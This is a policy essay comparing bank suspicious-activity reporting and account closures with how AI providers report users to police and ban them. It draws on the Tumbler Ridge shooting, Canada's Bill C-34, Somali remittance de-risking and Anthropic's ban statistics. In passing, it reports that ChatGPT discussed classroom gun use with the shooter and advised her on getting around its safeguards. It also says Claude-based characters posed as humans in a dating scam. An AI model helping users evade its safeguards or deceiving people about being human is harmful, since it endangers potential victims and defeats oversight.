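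The automatic cash reports look like the easiest ones to cut, but raising the $10,000 limit that triggers them would remove some information about suspects. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that in 2023 law enforcement agencies looked at fewer than 3 per cent of the reports filed over the previous decade. If the limit, which dates from 1972, had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have removed at least 90 per cent of the reports in each year since 2014. But the IRS objects that in 46 per cent of the investigations it opened in fiscal 2025, the main suspect had a cash report for less than $20,000. This doesn't prove that those reports were important to the cases.

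Telling banks which reports were useful could reduce the number of weak ones without lowering fines or raising reporting thresholds. In March 2025, the IRS's criminal investigators announced a programme to give banks such feedback. Its effectiveness is limited by how well the investigators record which reports helped them.

For fraud, speed may matter more than the number of reports. A SAR filed 30 days after the bank notices a payment is usually too late to save a victim's money. FinCEN runs a separate Rapid Response Program, which asks foreign financial intelligence units to help stop stolen funds soon after a victim or bank reports the theft. In fiscal 2025 it handled cases involving $362.6 million. Its partners froze about half of that, $182.2 million, and victims got back $95.5 million. The programme took only 392 referrals, and its success rate might fall if it accepted cases in which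 the money had already become hard to trace.

*The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, from the British security think tank RUSI, suggests moving resources from low-value reports to exchanges of this kind, such as the anti-scam centres in Singapore and Australia where companies and police work together. An AI provider could send such a centre the account numbers it finds in scammers' drafts.

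## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and reports to police by AI companies

AI companies already decide, case by case, whether to tell the police about a user. One such decision became public after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The case concerns violence rather than financial crime, but it is probably the best documented example of such a decision.

### What OpenAI decided in June 2025

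In June 2025 a ChatGPT user described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated system flagged the messages and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged company leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

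On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people, including five students at the local secondary school, and then herself. At least 25 others were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, after it learned of the shooting.

Two weeks later Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canadian ministers. Reviewers had considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. O'Leary did not mention any disagreement among staff, and the Journal's account of it comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

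OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. The company broke no law by not alerting police. Van Dort points out in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a post for a University of Minnesota law journal, that Canadian and American law both allow but do not require a company to disclose a user's data in an emergency.

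### A looser test in almost the same words

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun to revise its criteria several months before the letter, with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Reviewers who saw a possible risk of imminent violence could now refer a user even if the user had not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date. Under the new criteria, she said, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

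OpenAI's published wording has changed less than this suggests. An earlier blog post, which Al-Sibai covered for the news site Futurism, said the company "may" refer a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which OpenAI published in April, says the company does notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The harm must still be imminent, but reviewers need less evidence of it.

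Looser criteria for reporting users to police help with earlier cases only if someone reviews those cases again. O'Leary did not say whether OpenAI had reviewed earlier bans when it changed the criteria. A bank customer who keeps moving suspicious sums will set off new alerts, but a banned ChatGPT user either stops using the service or returns under another account. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users had missed. The company found it only after the shooter's name became public.

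It is much less clear that a report would have prevented the shooting. The government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP" could have done so (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). But the police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A call from OpenAI might have given them a reason to go back, or it might have added little to what they knew.

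Outsiders can't settle this yet, because much of the evidence is not public. In October, OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). Outsiders also don't know how many other users OpenAI banned for similar messages who never hurt anyone, so they can't say how many innocent families the police would have visited under a reporting threshold low enough to include this account.

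### Why the danger test leaves out laundering

American banks must report a customer as soon as they have "reason to suspect" a crime. OpenAI's old test was harder to meet. It required a credible risk rather than just a suspicion, and it covered only serious physical harm. The violence also had to be imminent, while banks mostly report on money that has already moved.

OpenAI now accepts weaker evidence, but this affects only the first of these. Suppose a reviewer at OpenAI reads a conversation in which the trafficker with the restaurant asks for invoices to explain $45,000 a week in extra deposits and says that the money came from drugs. The reviewer could be certain of the crime and still have nothing to report under the danger test, because the invoices don't put anyone in imminent physical danger. A bank employee would have to file a report with much less evidence.

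Fraud harms its victims more directly, but it fails the test for the same reason. The Poipet scammers who posed as police officers and demanded fines were taking people's savings, and losing savings is not a physical injury.

Some financial crimes involve such danger. Conversations in the Poipet network mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape, and a reviewer might reasonably conclude that a worker was about to be beaten. The provider would then be reporting to the police to rescue the user, though the report might also lead officers to the people running the scam. These cases will be a small minority, and ordinary laundering work, such as registering companies and writing invoices, will hardly ever meet the test.

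OpenAI can still choose to share information about fraud with the authorities, as it did in the Poipet case after a long investigation of a whole network. But it has published no threshold for when it will report a fraudster.

### What a bank has when it reports someone

A bank that suspects a customer can rely on arrangements the state has built up since 1970, but almost none of these exist for AI providers.

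| | American bank that suspects laundering | AI provider that suspects fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Must report | None |
| Recipient | FinCEN, which can compare reports from many firms | No designated agency |
| Form | A standard report with set fields | Whatever the provider decides to send |
| Liability | The customer generally can't sue | No comparable protection |
| Secrecy | Must not tell the customer | No general rule |

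The biggest practical problem may be that providers have no suitable recipient for their reports. Suppose a provider notices that someone, probably in Cambodia, is using an account to write love letters to a man who seems to live in Ohio. The police in Ohio have no complaint from a victim and no power to act in Cambodia, and the provider may not know the man's full name. A central agency could keep the tip until the man's bank reported a strange transfer, then connect the two. For that to work, the provider would have to include details that also appear in bank reports, such as account numbers, phone numbers and cryptocurrency addresses, and a standard form would prompt it to look for them.

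OpenAI's practice on secrecy is nearly the opposite of a bank's. Under its policy on government requests for user data (OpenAI, 2026), when a government demands information about a user, the company tells the user before handing it over, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional, such as an emergency where a warning could put someone in danger. This protects people from secret surveillance and gives them a chance to object. It would also give the restaurant owner time to empty his accounts, unless investigators had obtained a court order forbidding OpenAI from telling him.

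### What American law lets a provider disclose

Even a provider that wanted to report every fraudster it found might not be free to do so. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law from 1986, generally prohibits companies that carry or store people's communications from disclosing their contents. Van Dort describes the exception for emergencies, which lets a company disclose messages if it believes in good faith that "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI's own policy uses nearly the same words, so its threshold for telling the police partly reflects what the law allows.

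The Act has other exceptions, including for disclosures that the user has consented to and for those needed to protect the provider's own rights or property. These may explain how a provider can pass on some information about scam networks, but neither is a general permission to report crime. Congress wrote the Act with services like email in mind, where a company carries messages between other people, so an AI provider could argue that it is a party to the conversation and therefore freer to disclose it. That argument is untested, and a cautious lawyer would advise against relying on it to disclose the conversations of thousands of users.

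OpenAI's policy follows the Act's approach. American investigators need a subpoena, court order or search warrant to get basic account information, and a warrant or its equivalent to get the conversations. They must also identify the account and the period they want. If they ask OpenAI to preserve the data while they prepare the paperwork, it will keep the data for 90 days and can extend this by another 90. Without such a request, the records may no longer exist by the time the warrant arrives.

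A warrant works if investigators already suspect someone. A detective who finds ChatGPT open on the restaurant owner's laptop can get one for his conversations. But if nobody suspects the owner, nobody will ask for them, and the provider may be the only one who knows there is a reason to ask. SARs exist to deal with this problem in banking.

Governments send OpenAI few requests for data, given how many users it has. In the second half of 2025 OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in response to 62. It also received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data in one case. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026. The page gives no figure for how often OpenAI went to the police on its own initiative, so the public can't see what difference the looser criteria have made.

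### The one crime that providers must report

American law does require online providers to report one kind of crime. A provider that learns of child sexual abuse material on its service must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs a national clearing house called the CyberTipline. A report may include the material itself and information about the user and the child. NCMEC reviews the report and passes it to the relevant police force in the United States or abroad. According to Van Dort, a provider with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to report, and more for repeated violations.

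The law does not require providers to search for the material, but many do. OpenAI alone sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. At that rate it would send about 253,000 in a year, roughly two-fifths of the number of SARs that the 19 large banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey filed in 2017.

Some of the 126,597 reports may concern the same offender. OpenAI has explained previously that it may send several reports about the same user or image, and that the total includes follow-up reports on the worst cases. It does not publish how many of its reports the police could act on or how many led to an arrest. For SARs, too, it is much easier to find how many were sent than how many helped.

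NCMEC fills several of the gaps in the table above. It gives providers a single recipient and a standard channel for reports, and its staff review the reports before the police see them. A government could set up a similar body for fraud, or ask FinCEN to do the job.

The reports would be much harder to get right. An image of child abuse is illegal whoever holds it, with narrow exceptions, and software can recognise a known image by comparing its digital fingerprint with a list. The company doesn't have to guess what the user intends to do with it. A romantic message in Portuguese is illegal only if it is part of a fraud, and it contains nothing to match against a list. The closest financial equivalent of a known image would be an account number or cryptocurrency address that victims have already reported. If one appeared in payment instructions a user was drafting, the provider would have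 something definite to report. But it would have to make an exception for victims, who may paste the same instructions into ChatGPT to ask whether they are genuine.

### Canada's bill

After the shooting, Canada's government included AI chatbots in a broader bill on online safety. The Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), or Bill C-34, had its first reading on 10 June. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP about a user. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

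That is close to the standard for banks, and it does not require the danger to be imminent. But the bill only provides for guidelines on when a company "should" notify the police. Large chatbot services would have to tell the commission what criteria they use, "if any", and how many times they notified the police. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. The law firm DLA Piper, in Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*, likewise describes this part of the bill as a duty to publish policies and statistics rather than a duty to report.

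Publishing the numbers would still be an improvement. If one company reported 2,000 users a year to police and a rival of similar size reported 20, the commission could ask both to explain the difference.

The bill would also require a chatbot to break off a conversation if the user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they could talk to a human. It would not require companies to search conversations for harmful content. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, puts the maximum administrative penalty at $10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

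The bill and the guidelines on notifying the police barely cover financial crime. The bill lists seven kinds of harmful content, including incitement to violence, hatred and the sexual abuse of children, but not fraud or money laundering. The guidelines cover only death and serious injury.

One provision is relevant to fraud. It would require companies to reduce the risk of their chatbots posing as human beings, as Claude's invented characters did on the Chinese studio's dating apps. But the duty would fall on the operator of the chatbot service, which in that case was the fraudster. The government could later add other harmful behaviour by regulation, and might include helping with scams. Companies would then have to make their chatbots less likely to help with scams, but they still wouldn't have to report the people who asked.

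Parliament has not yet passed the bill. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026), a post on a Canadian media policy blog, says the committee studying the bill had one day of public testimony left in early December and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can probably pass the bill in the form it wants. In *Regulator First, Rules Later*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) counts roughly 50 important decisions that the bill still leaves to the cabinet or the new commission.

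British Columbia has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held to account. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies as it does to others. Robert Diab, a law professor quoted in The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026), also thinks the existing offences and Bill C-34 would be enough. He says the bill would make it easier to bring cases like this one to court because it sets out legal duties for AI companies.

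According to Van Dort, the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to inform the authorities promptly if they find content that suggests a serious threat to someone's life or safety. It too leaves out crimes that threaten only people's money.

### Should AI providers have to report fraud?

Van Dort supports a wider American duty for AI providers to report serious threats. Providers would send cases to a tipline, where independent experts would decide which to pass to the police. Company managers would no longer have to make that decision alone, as OpenAI's did in June 2025, and every provider would follow the same standard.

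A duty to report would also deal with a conflict of interest. In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had discussed the use of a gun in a classroom with the Tumbler Ridge shooter and advised her on getting around its safeguards. If that is accurate, a report to the police in 2025 would have drawn attention to a serious failure by OpenAI's own product. There is no evidence that this influenced the decision not to report her. But any provider that reports a user for fraud may have to show investigators how much its model helped, which gives it a reason to close the account quietly instead. Banks have a similar reason to stay silent when their own staff have been careless, which is partly why the law requires them to report.

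Another argument for reporting fraud is that scam syndicates use models from several companies, and each company sees only part of the work. A central agency that received reports from all of them could notice that the same phone number appeared in three of the reports.

The first objection concerns people whom a provider reports by mistake. Van Dort acknowledges that a police visit can frighten an innocent person and end in violence. A mistaken fraud report would probably have a less dramatic result, such as a database entry that the user never learns about and can't correct. It might also attach a record of private conversations to the user's name.

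Fear of being reported may also change how people use a model. Al-Sibai reports that users were angry to learn that OpenAI scanned conversations and might pass some to the police, but nobody seems to have measured whether they stopped confiding in ChatGPT as a result. In the case of fraud, the loss could be considerable, because by OpenAI's estimate people use ChatGPT to check for scams far more often than scammers use it to run them. Someone who has sent money to a scammer, and perhaps passed some on for them, badly needs advice but might not ask for it if the question could reach the police.

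Penalties could make both problems worse. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece republished by a Canadian civil liberties group, argues that large fines will push chatbot companies to watch their users more closely and send more conversations to the police. As introduced, the bill does not make reporting compulsory, so a company would not be fined merely for not reporting a user. But a company that fears lawsuits, or is unsure what the commission will expect, may report too much to be safe. The government's legal review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

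A compulsory reporting system for fraud would face the same pressure on a larger scale. Violent threats are rare and reviewers can often recognise them, but requests that might be connected with fraud include much ordinary business writing. Heavy fines for missed cases would probably lead AI providers to over-report, as in Takáts's crying-wolf model.

Letting providers report fraud would be a more modest step. Congress could add an exception to the Stored Communications Act for strong evidence of fraud, name an agency to receive the information, and protect providers from lawsuits if they followed the rules. It could limit the exception to details that help stop a payment or identify a victim, such as account numbers, phone numbers and cryptocurrency addresses, and still require a warrant for the rest of the conversation. A provider could then warn a bank's investigators about an account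 within hours of finding its number in a scammer's draft. But providers could still choose not to look for fraud.

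## Account closures: Somali money transfers and banned AI users

A company that suspects a customer can close the account instead of reporting them, and it rarely has to prove anything first. Some banks have gone further by de-risking, which means closing or refusing accounts for a whole class of customers instead of judging each one's risk. The best-known example of such a class is the firms that send Somali migrants' money home.

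Somalia lacked a banking system, so a migrant in Minneapolis who wanted to send her mother $200 took the cash to a money-transfer firm. The firm bundled it with other customers' money and wired the total abroad from its own American bank account, and an agent in Somalia paid the mother. If the firm lost that account, it could no longer send the wire.

Oxfam's *Hanging by a Thread* put these payments at about $1.3 billion a year, more than Somalia received in aid and foreign investment combined. They made up between 25 and 45 per cent of the economy, a wide range because the statistics were poor. According to Oxfam's *As the cycle of crisis continues in Somalia*, over 40 per cent of the population relied on them for basic needs such as food and health care.

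### Barclays gives notice

In May 2013 Barclays told Dahabshiil, one of the largest of these firms, that it would close the firm's accounts. Dahabshiil was one of 250 transfer firms the bank wanted to drop, according to IBTimes UK's *Dahabshiil Wins Injunction Against Barclays Bank to Keep Money Flowing to Somalia*. Barclays said it feared unwittingly helping criminals or terrorists. It also feared being fined, and cited other banks' "fines of hundreds of millions", according to FinTech Futures' *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures*. Dahabshiil had been a customer for 15 years and said its controls were sound.

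Dahabshiil sued, claiming that Barclays was abusing a dominant market position. On 5 November 2013 the High Court ordered the bank to keep providing services until a trial or a further order, as Brick Court Chambers' *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013) reports. The British government had meanwhile announced measures to help Somali remittances. These steps delayed the closures, but Barclays went ahead with them in 2014.

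The legal argument depended on Dahabshiil having few other banks to turn to. Someone banned by one of several competing AI providers would struggle to make the same argument.

### The last bank in California

Merchants Bank of California was a tiny bank, with $81 million in assets, that specialised in serving money-transfer firms. As larger banks left the business, it came to handle most transfers from the United States to Somalia. In June 2014 its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued an order against it, apparently because the bank had not properly monitored where the money went, according to the Center for Global Development's *And Then There Were None?* (2015). Merchants closed the Somali firms' accounts on 6 February 2015.

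The payments "all but ceased", according to American Banker's *Remittances Cut, Somali & U.S. Politicians Demand Action*. Twelve members of Congress asked the secretary of state for an emergency meeting. GBH's *Terrorism Fears Complicate Money Transfers for Somali Americans* (2015) reports that a transfer firm near Atlanta closed. The head of a Somali American trade association urged small firms to try local banks in Minnesota, and some of those banks agreed to help, although nobody knew for how long.

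During the coronavirus pandemic, one operator told Sahan Journal, a Minnesota news site, that 80 per cent of Somali money transfer firms had no bank. These firms had been flying cash to Dubai instead, until travel restrictions stopped them.

Somalis abroad still sent home $1.73 billion in 2023, about 16.5 per cent of Somalia's GDP, according to an article republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. This figure may not be comparable with Oxfam's, and neither shows how much more families would have received if the banks had not closed the accounts.

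There is less evidence about fees. American Banker's *Calif. Bank Reverses Course on Somali Money Transfers*, written during an earlier reprieve, reports that people working to keep the transfers going expected closures to raise prices and push the money underground. Flying cash to Dubai must cost something, but there is no reliable figure for how much of that cost the families paid. Flying cash also leaves investigators with fewer records than a wire does, so the closures probably made Somali payments harder to police.

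### Why closing the account pays

Suppose a bank earns $20,000 a year from a small transfer firm and spends $12,000 on checking it. The bank thinks there is a 1 in 5,000 chance each year that the account will lead to a $100 million fine. The expected fine is therefore $20,000 a year, and the bank is better off without the customer. The table compares this firm with three variations, all with invented numbers.

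| Account | Yearly income | Cost of checks | Expected fine | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transfer firm | $20,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 | −$12,000 |
| Same firm, no risk of a fine | $20,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| Same firm, half the income, no risk of a fine | $10,000 | $12,000 | $0 | −$2,000 |
| Large transfer firm, five times as likely to cause a fine | $200,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 |

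The bank drops the small firm and keeps the large one, although the large one is more likely to lead to a fine. In the first row, the bank would keep the small firm only if the chance of a fine were below 1 in 12,500. A bank cannot estimate a risk that small for one customer, so it is tempted to make one decision for all transfer firms.

The table also leaves out the cost to families. If the small firm has 2,000 customers and each pays $10 a month more to send money another way, together they pay an extra $240,000 a year. The bank bears none of that cost and saves $12,000.

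The third row shows that a bank may close an account even if it doesn't fear punishment. In its first strategy on de-risking, summarised in *FACT SHEET* (2023), the US Treasury found that profitability was the main factor in these decisions. Banks also have commercial and political reasons for dropping customers that are unrelated to laundering.

But the cost of AML checks is part of what makes a customer unprofitable. The law firm Davis Polk complains in *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* that the Treasury played down the government's role. The Somali cases support that complaint, since Barclays mentioned fines and Merchants acted after a regulator's order. It is unclear how much the small profits mattered in these cases, because American banks do not have to disclose what they earn from remittances.

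According to ReliefWeb, a 2013 study led by Manuel Orozco of the Inter-American Dialogue found that banks closed the accounts of Somali-American firms at nearly twice the rate of Latin American firms, without giving specific reasons. The gap suggests that where the money was going mattered. The banks may still have been right about the risk, because an armed group that the United States lists as terrorist operates in Somalia.

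### Exporters and charities

The best measurement of harm comes from correspondent banking. In *Broken Relationships*, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues followed exporters in emerging Europe whose local banks had lost a foreign bank that handled their international payments. The companies' exports fell significantly, especially among small and medium-sized firms. Selling more at home made up only part of the loss, so revenue and employment shrank, and some firms closed. Countries' total exports also fell, so competitors with better-connected banks did not take over all the lost sales.

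These exporters kept their own accounts but suffered because a foreign bank had cut off their bank. Borchert, de Haas and colleagues also surveyed 93 local banks for an earlier policy brief, *How the withdrawal of global correspondent banks hurts Emerging Europe* (2021). Many of the banks had particular trouble reaching the American financial system, and new partners in Russia and Austria could only partly replace the old ones. The research measures the harm to honest companies but not how much laundering the closures prevented, so it can't show whether the closures were worth it.

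Charities working in dangerous countries have similar difficulties. Orrick's *Treasury announces strategy to address financial institution de-risking* (2023) reports that the Treasury's strategy lists them among the customers banks most often drop, along with small and medium-sized transfer firms and foreign banks that send few payments. Charities can be harmed by the closure of transfer firms' accounts as well as their own, because some aid groups in Somalia relied on Dahabshiil to move their money. The evidence on charities is mostly testimony and surveys, and it is less precise than the export figures.

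### The American order on fair banking

American policy on account closures has since changed, mainly because conservatives complained that banks were rejecting them for their views. In August 2025 President Trump signed an order against "politicized or unlawful debanking". DLA Piper's *“Fair banking” Executive Order targets politicized debanking and reputational risk* (2025) describes this as restricting services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs or lawful business. The order required regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a risk in its own right. According to Nelson and Moran's *Executive Order Briefing* (2025), agencies also had to review past practices and get affected customers reinstated.

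In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a final rule that bars them from criticising or penalising a bank over reputation risk. The Federal Reserve had proposed a similar rule in February.

The OCC then published a review of the nine largest banks it supervises. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) reports that the review drew on nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of documents. PNC had refused credit to a media company after staff objected to its conservative owners, and Capital One had turned away abortion-rights groups and a gun-rights group. The OCC could not say how common such cases were. It accepted that AML duties can justify refusing a customer, but warned that banks could also use them as a "pretext".

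Rules against unfair account closures are difficult to enforce because a bank that must not mention politics can write "financial crime risk" in the file, and secrecy about suspicious activity reports makes that claim hard to check.

The new rule would do little for the small transfer firm in the table, because it leaves the fine for AML failures in place. FinCEN's proposal to punish only the most serious failures would help the firm more.

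Other measures work in the opposite direction. In January 2026 the Treasury announced investigations of four money-transfer businesses in Minnesota, as part of a campaign against benefits fraud. It also ordered banks and transfer firms in two Minnesota counties to report extra details of foreign transfers of $3,000 or more. The Treasury has since extended that order for another 180 days, according to its notice *Renews Order Requiring Enhanced Reporting When Money is Transferred*. Most Somali family payments are only a few hundred dollars, below the reporting threshold, but the extra work gives banks another reason to avoid the firms that send them. Truthdig's *Feds Making It Harder for Immigrants to Send Money to Family* reports that Somali Americans feel unfairly accused.

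*As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reported in June that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost their accounts in recent months. Experts thought banks were responding to the administration's immigration policies. The government was therefore making some lawful customers riskier to keep while telling banks to keep them.

### Eleven million banned accounts

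AI providers close accounts on a much larger scale than banks do. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The table combines its figures with those from the company's earlier reports.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
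| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | about 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic does not break its bans down by reason, so nobody outside the company knows how many were for fraud. One reseller can also open thousands of accounts, so a campaign against resellers could produce a huge number of bans while affecting few honest people.

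The figures caused anger in China in October, after a wave of bans there. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, took the low success rate as proof that appeals are nearly useless and that Anthropic would rather ban thousands of innocent users than miss one offender. But most appeals would also fail if most of the bans were correct.

### What a reversal rate can show

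The 42,000 reversals are the best evidence of wrongful bans, because Anthropic changed its own decision in those cases. The figure is an approximate minimum, since a company might restore a few accounts out of leniency. The maximum is unknown. About 11 million bans were never appealed, and if the same share of those were wrongful as were reversed on appeal, the total would be about 1.2 million.

That is probably too high, because a reseller with 5,000 fake accounts is unlikely to appeal for each one, while someone who has lost a year of work has a strong reason to appeal. But many honest people don't appeal. A casual user may just open an account with another company, and someone who writes poor English may not know how to argue their case.

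The appeal process also affects the success rate of appeals. *AppealMod* (2023) describes a system for Reddit that adds steps to ban appeals so that volunteer moderators have fewer to read. If such steps discourage hopeless appeals, the success rate rises even though the bans haven't changed. The steps may also discourage honest users who are short of time, in which case the figures miss their wrongful bans.

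For the same reason, the jump from 3.3 to 10.6 per cent has several possible explanations. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become better at correcting them. A reviewer who sees only the data that led to the ban may also repeat the original mistake, and the company would then count a wrongful ban as a failed appeal.

A random audit would be much more informative. If independent reviewers examined 1,000 bans chosen at random and found 100 of them wrong, the true share of wrong bans would probably lie between about 8 and 12 per cent. Some cases would remain unclear, as they do at banks.

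### A Russian passport in New Zealand

Anthropic bans accounts opened from countries it does not serve, which include Russia and China. In October 2026 some users said it had banned them for their nationality instead. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. He paid for Claude and used it for work. He lost his account immediately after uploading his Russian passport for an identity check.

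Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported similar bans. One of them published Anthropic's explanation, in which the company wrote that its systems had found "a large number of signals" of a violation and that staff had confirmed this, but did not specify what he had done. Another user appealed without success.

Anthropic's published policy restricts access by country, not citizenship, and some people with Chinese passports passed the same check. According to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality caused the bans. The reports come from the users, who may have left something out, such as earlier use from Russia, so they don't prove that the bans were wrongful. But if the users are right, the check treated a passport as evidence of where someone lives, which doesn't work for migrants.

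Bans can also affect people who did nothing to attract suspicion. The blog post *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately* mentions recent reports of whole companies losing access. A large company can ask its account manager what happened, but a four-person start-up may have only the appeal form.

### How far the parallel goes

Losing an AI service is usually much less serious than losing a bank. The New Zealand user could switch to another provider that afternoon, whereas a Somali transfer firm without a bank could not legally wire money. Each of Dahabshiil's accounts also served thousands of families, while most AI accounts serve one person.

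AI providers also have no duty to catch financial criminals and face no fine for missing one, so they lack the strongest incentive for de-risking. A law could create it. Suppose a provider flags a group of subscribers who each pay $240 a year, and 1 per cent of them are fraudsters. If the law fined the provider $1 million for each fraudster it kept, and the authorities discovered one in ten, keeping a flagged subscriber would cost an expected $1,000 a year. The provider would ban them all, including 99 innocent people for every fraudster. It would have even less reason to keep flagged users of the free service, who pay no subscription.

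Such a law would also weaken the best protection users have now, which is that they can go to another provider. If every company faced the same fine, each would have reason to avoid the same people, as happened when one bank after another dropped the Somali firms. They would all be suspicious of migrants with foreign documents, people who connect from high-risk countries, and small firms that share an account or a payment card. Sharing lists of banned users would have a similar effect.

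Some banned users would still use AI through resellers or open-weight models, much as the Somali firms found a way to move cash. But a student who needs the best model for a class, or a business that has built its product on such a model, may not find an equally good substitute.

### Protecting people who are wrongly banned

A banned user first needs to know why they were banned. American banks may explain a closure as long as they don't reveal a suspicious activity report, and Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that the law should make them do so. AI providers have no comparable secrecy rule in most cases, so they have less excuse for not explaining a ban. A full explanation would teach scammers how to avoid detection, but a provider could name the type of problem, such as location, payment, resale or the content of a conversation.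 The man in New Zealand could then have sent his visa and a recent bill.

Anthropic already lets banned users appeal, and those on its consumer plans can still export their data. A person who did not make the original decision should review each appeal, consider any new evidence and reply by a deadline. This would be affordable even at the present scale. At ten minutes each, the 398,000 appeals of early 2026 would have required about 64 full-time reviewers, while reviewing all 11.4 million bans would have required more than 1,800. If the provider reverses a paying customer's ban, it should also refund the unused part of the subscription or restore the lost time.

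In doubtful cases a provider could reduce access instead of removing it. A scam centre needs volume, so a limit of 50 messages a day and a block on connecting other software would remove most of the model's usefulness to it. A student or a shopkeeper could still do most days' work during the review. A scammer with hundreds of accounts could get around the limit, so the provider would have to apply it across all the accounts it had linked. If the evidence of fraud is strong, the provider should still ban the account at once, because a victim may be about to pay.
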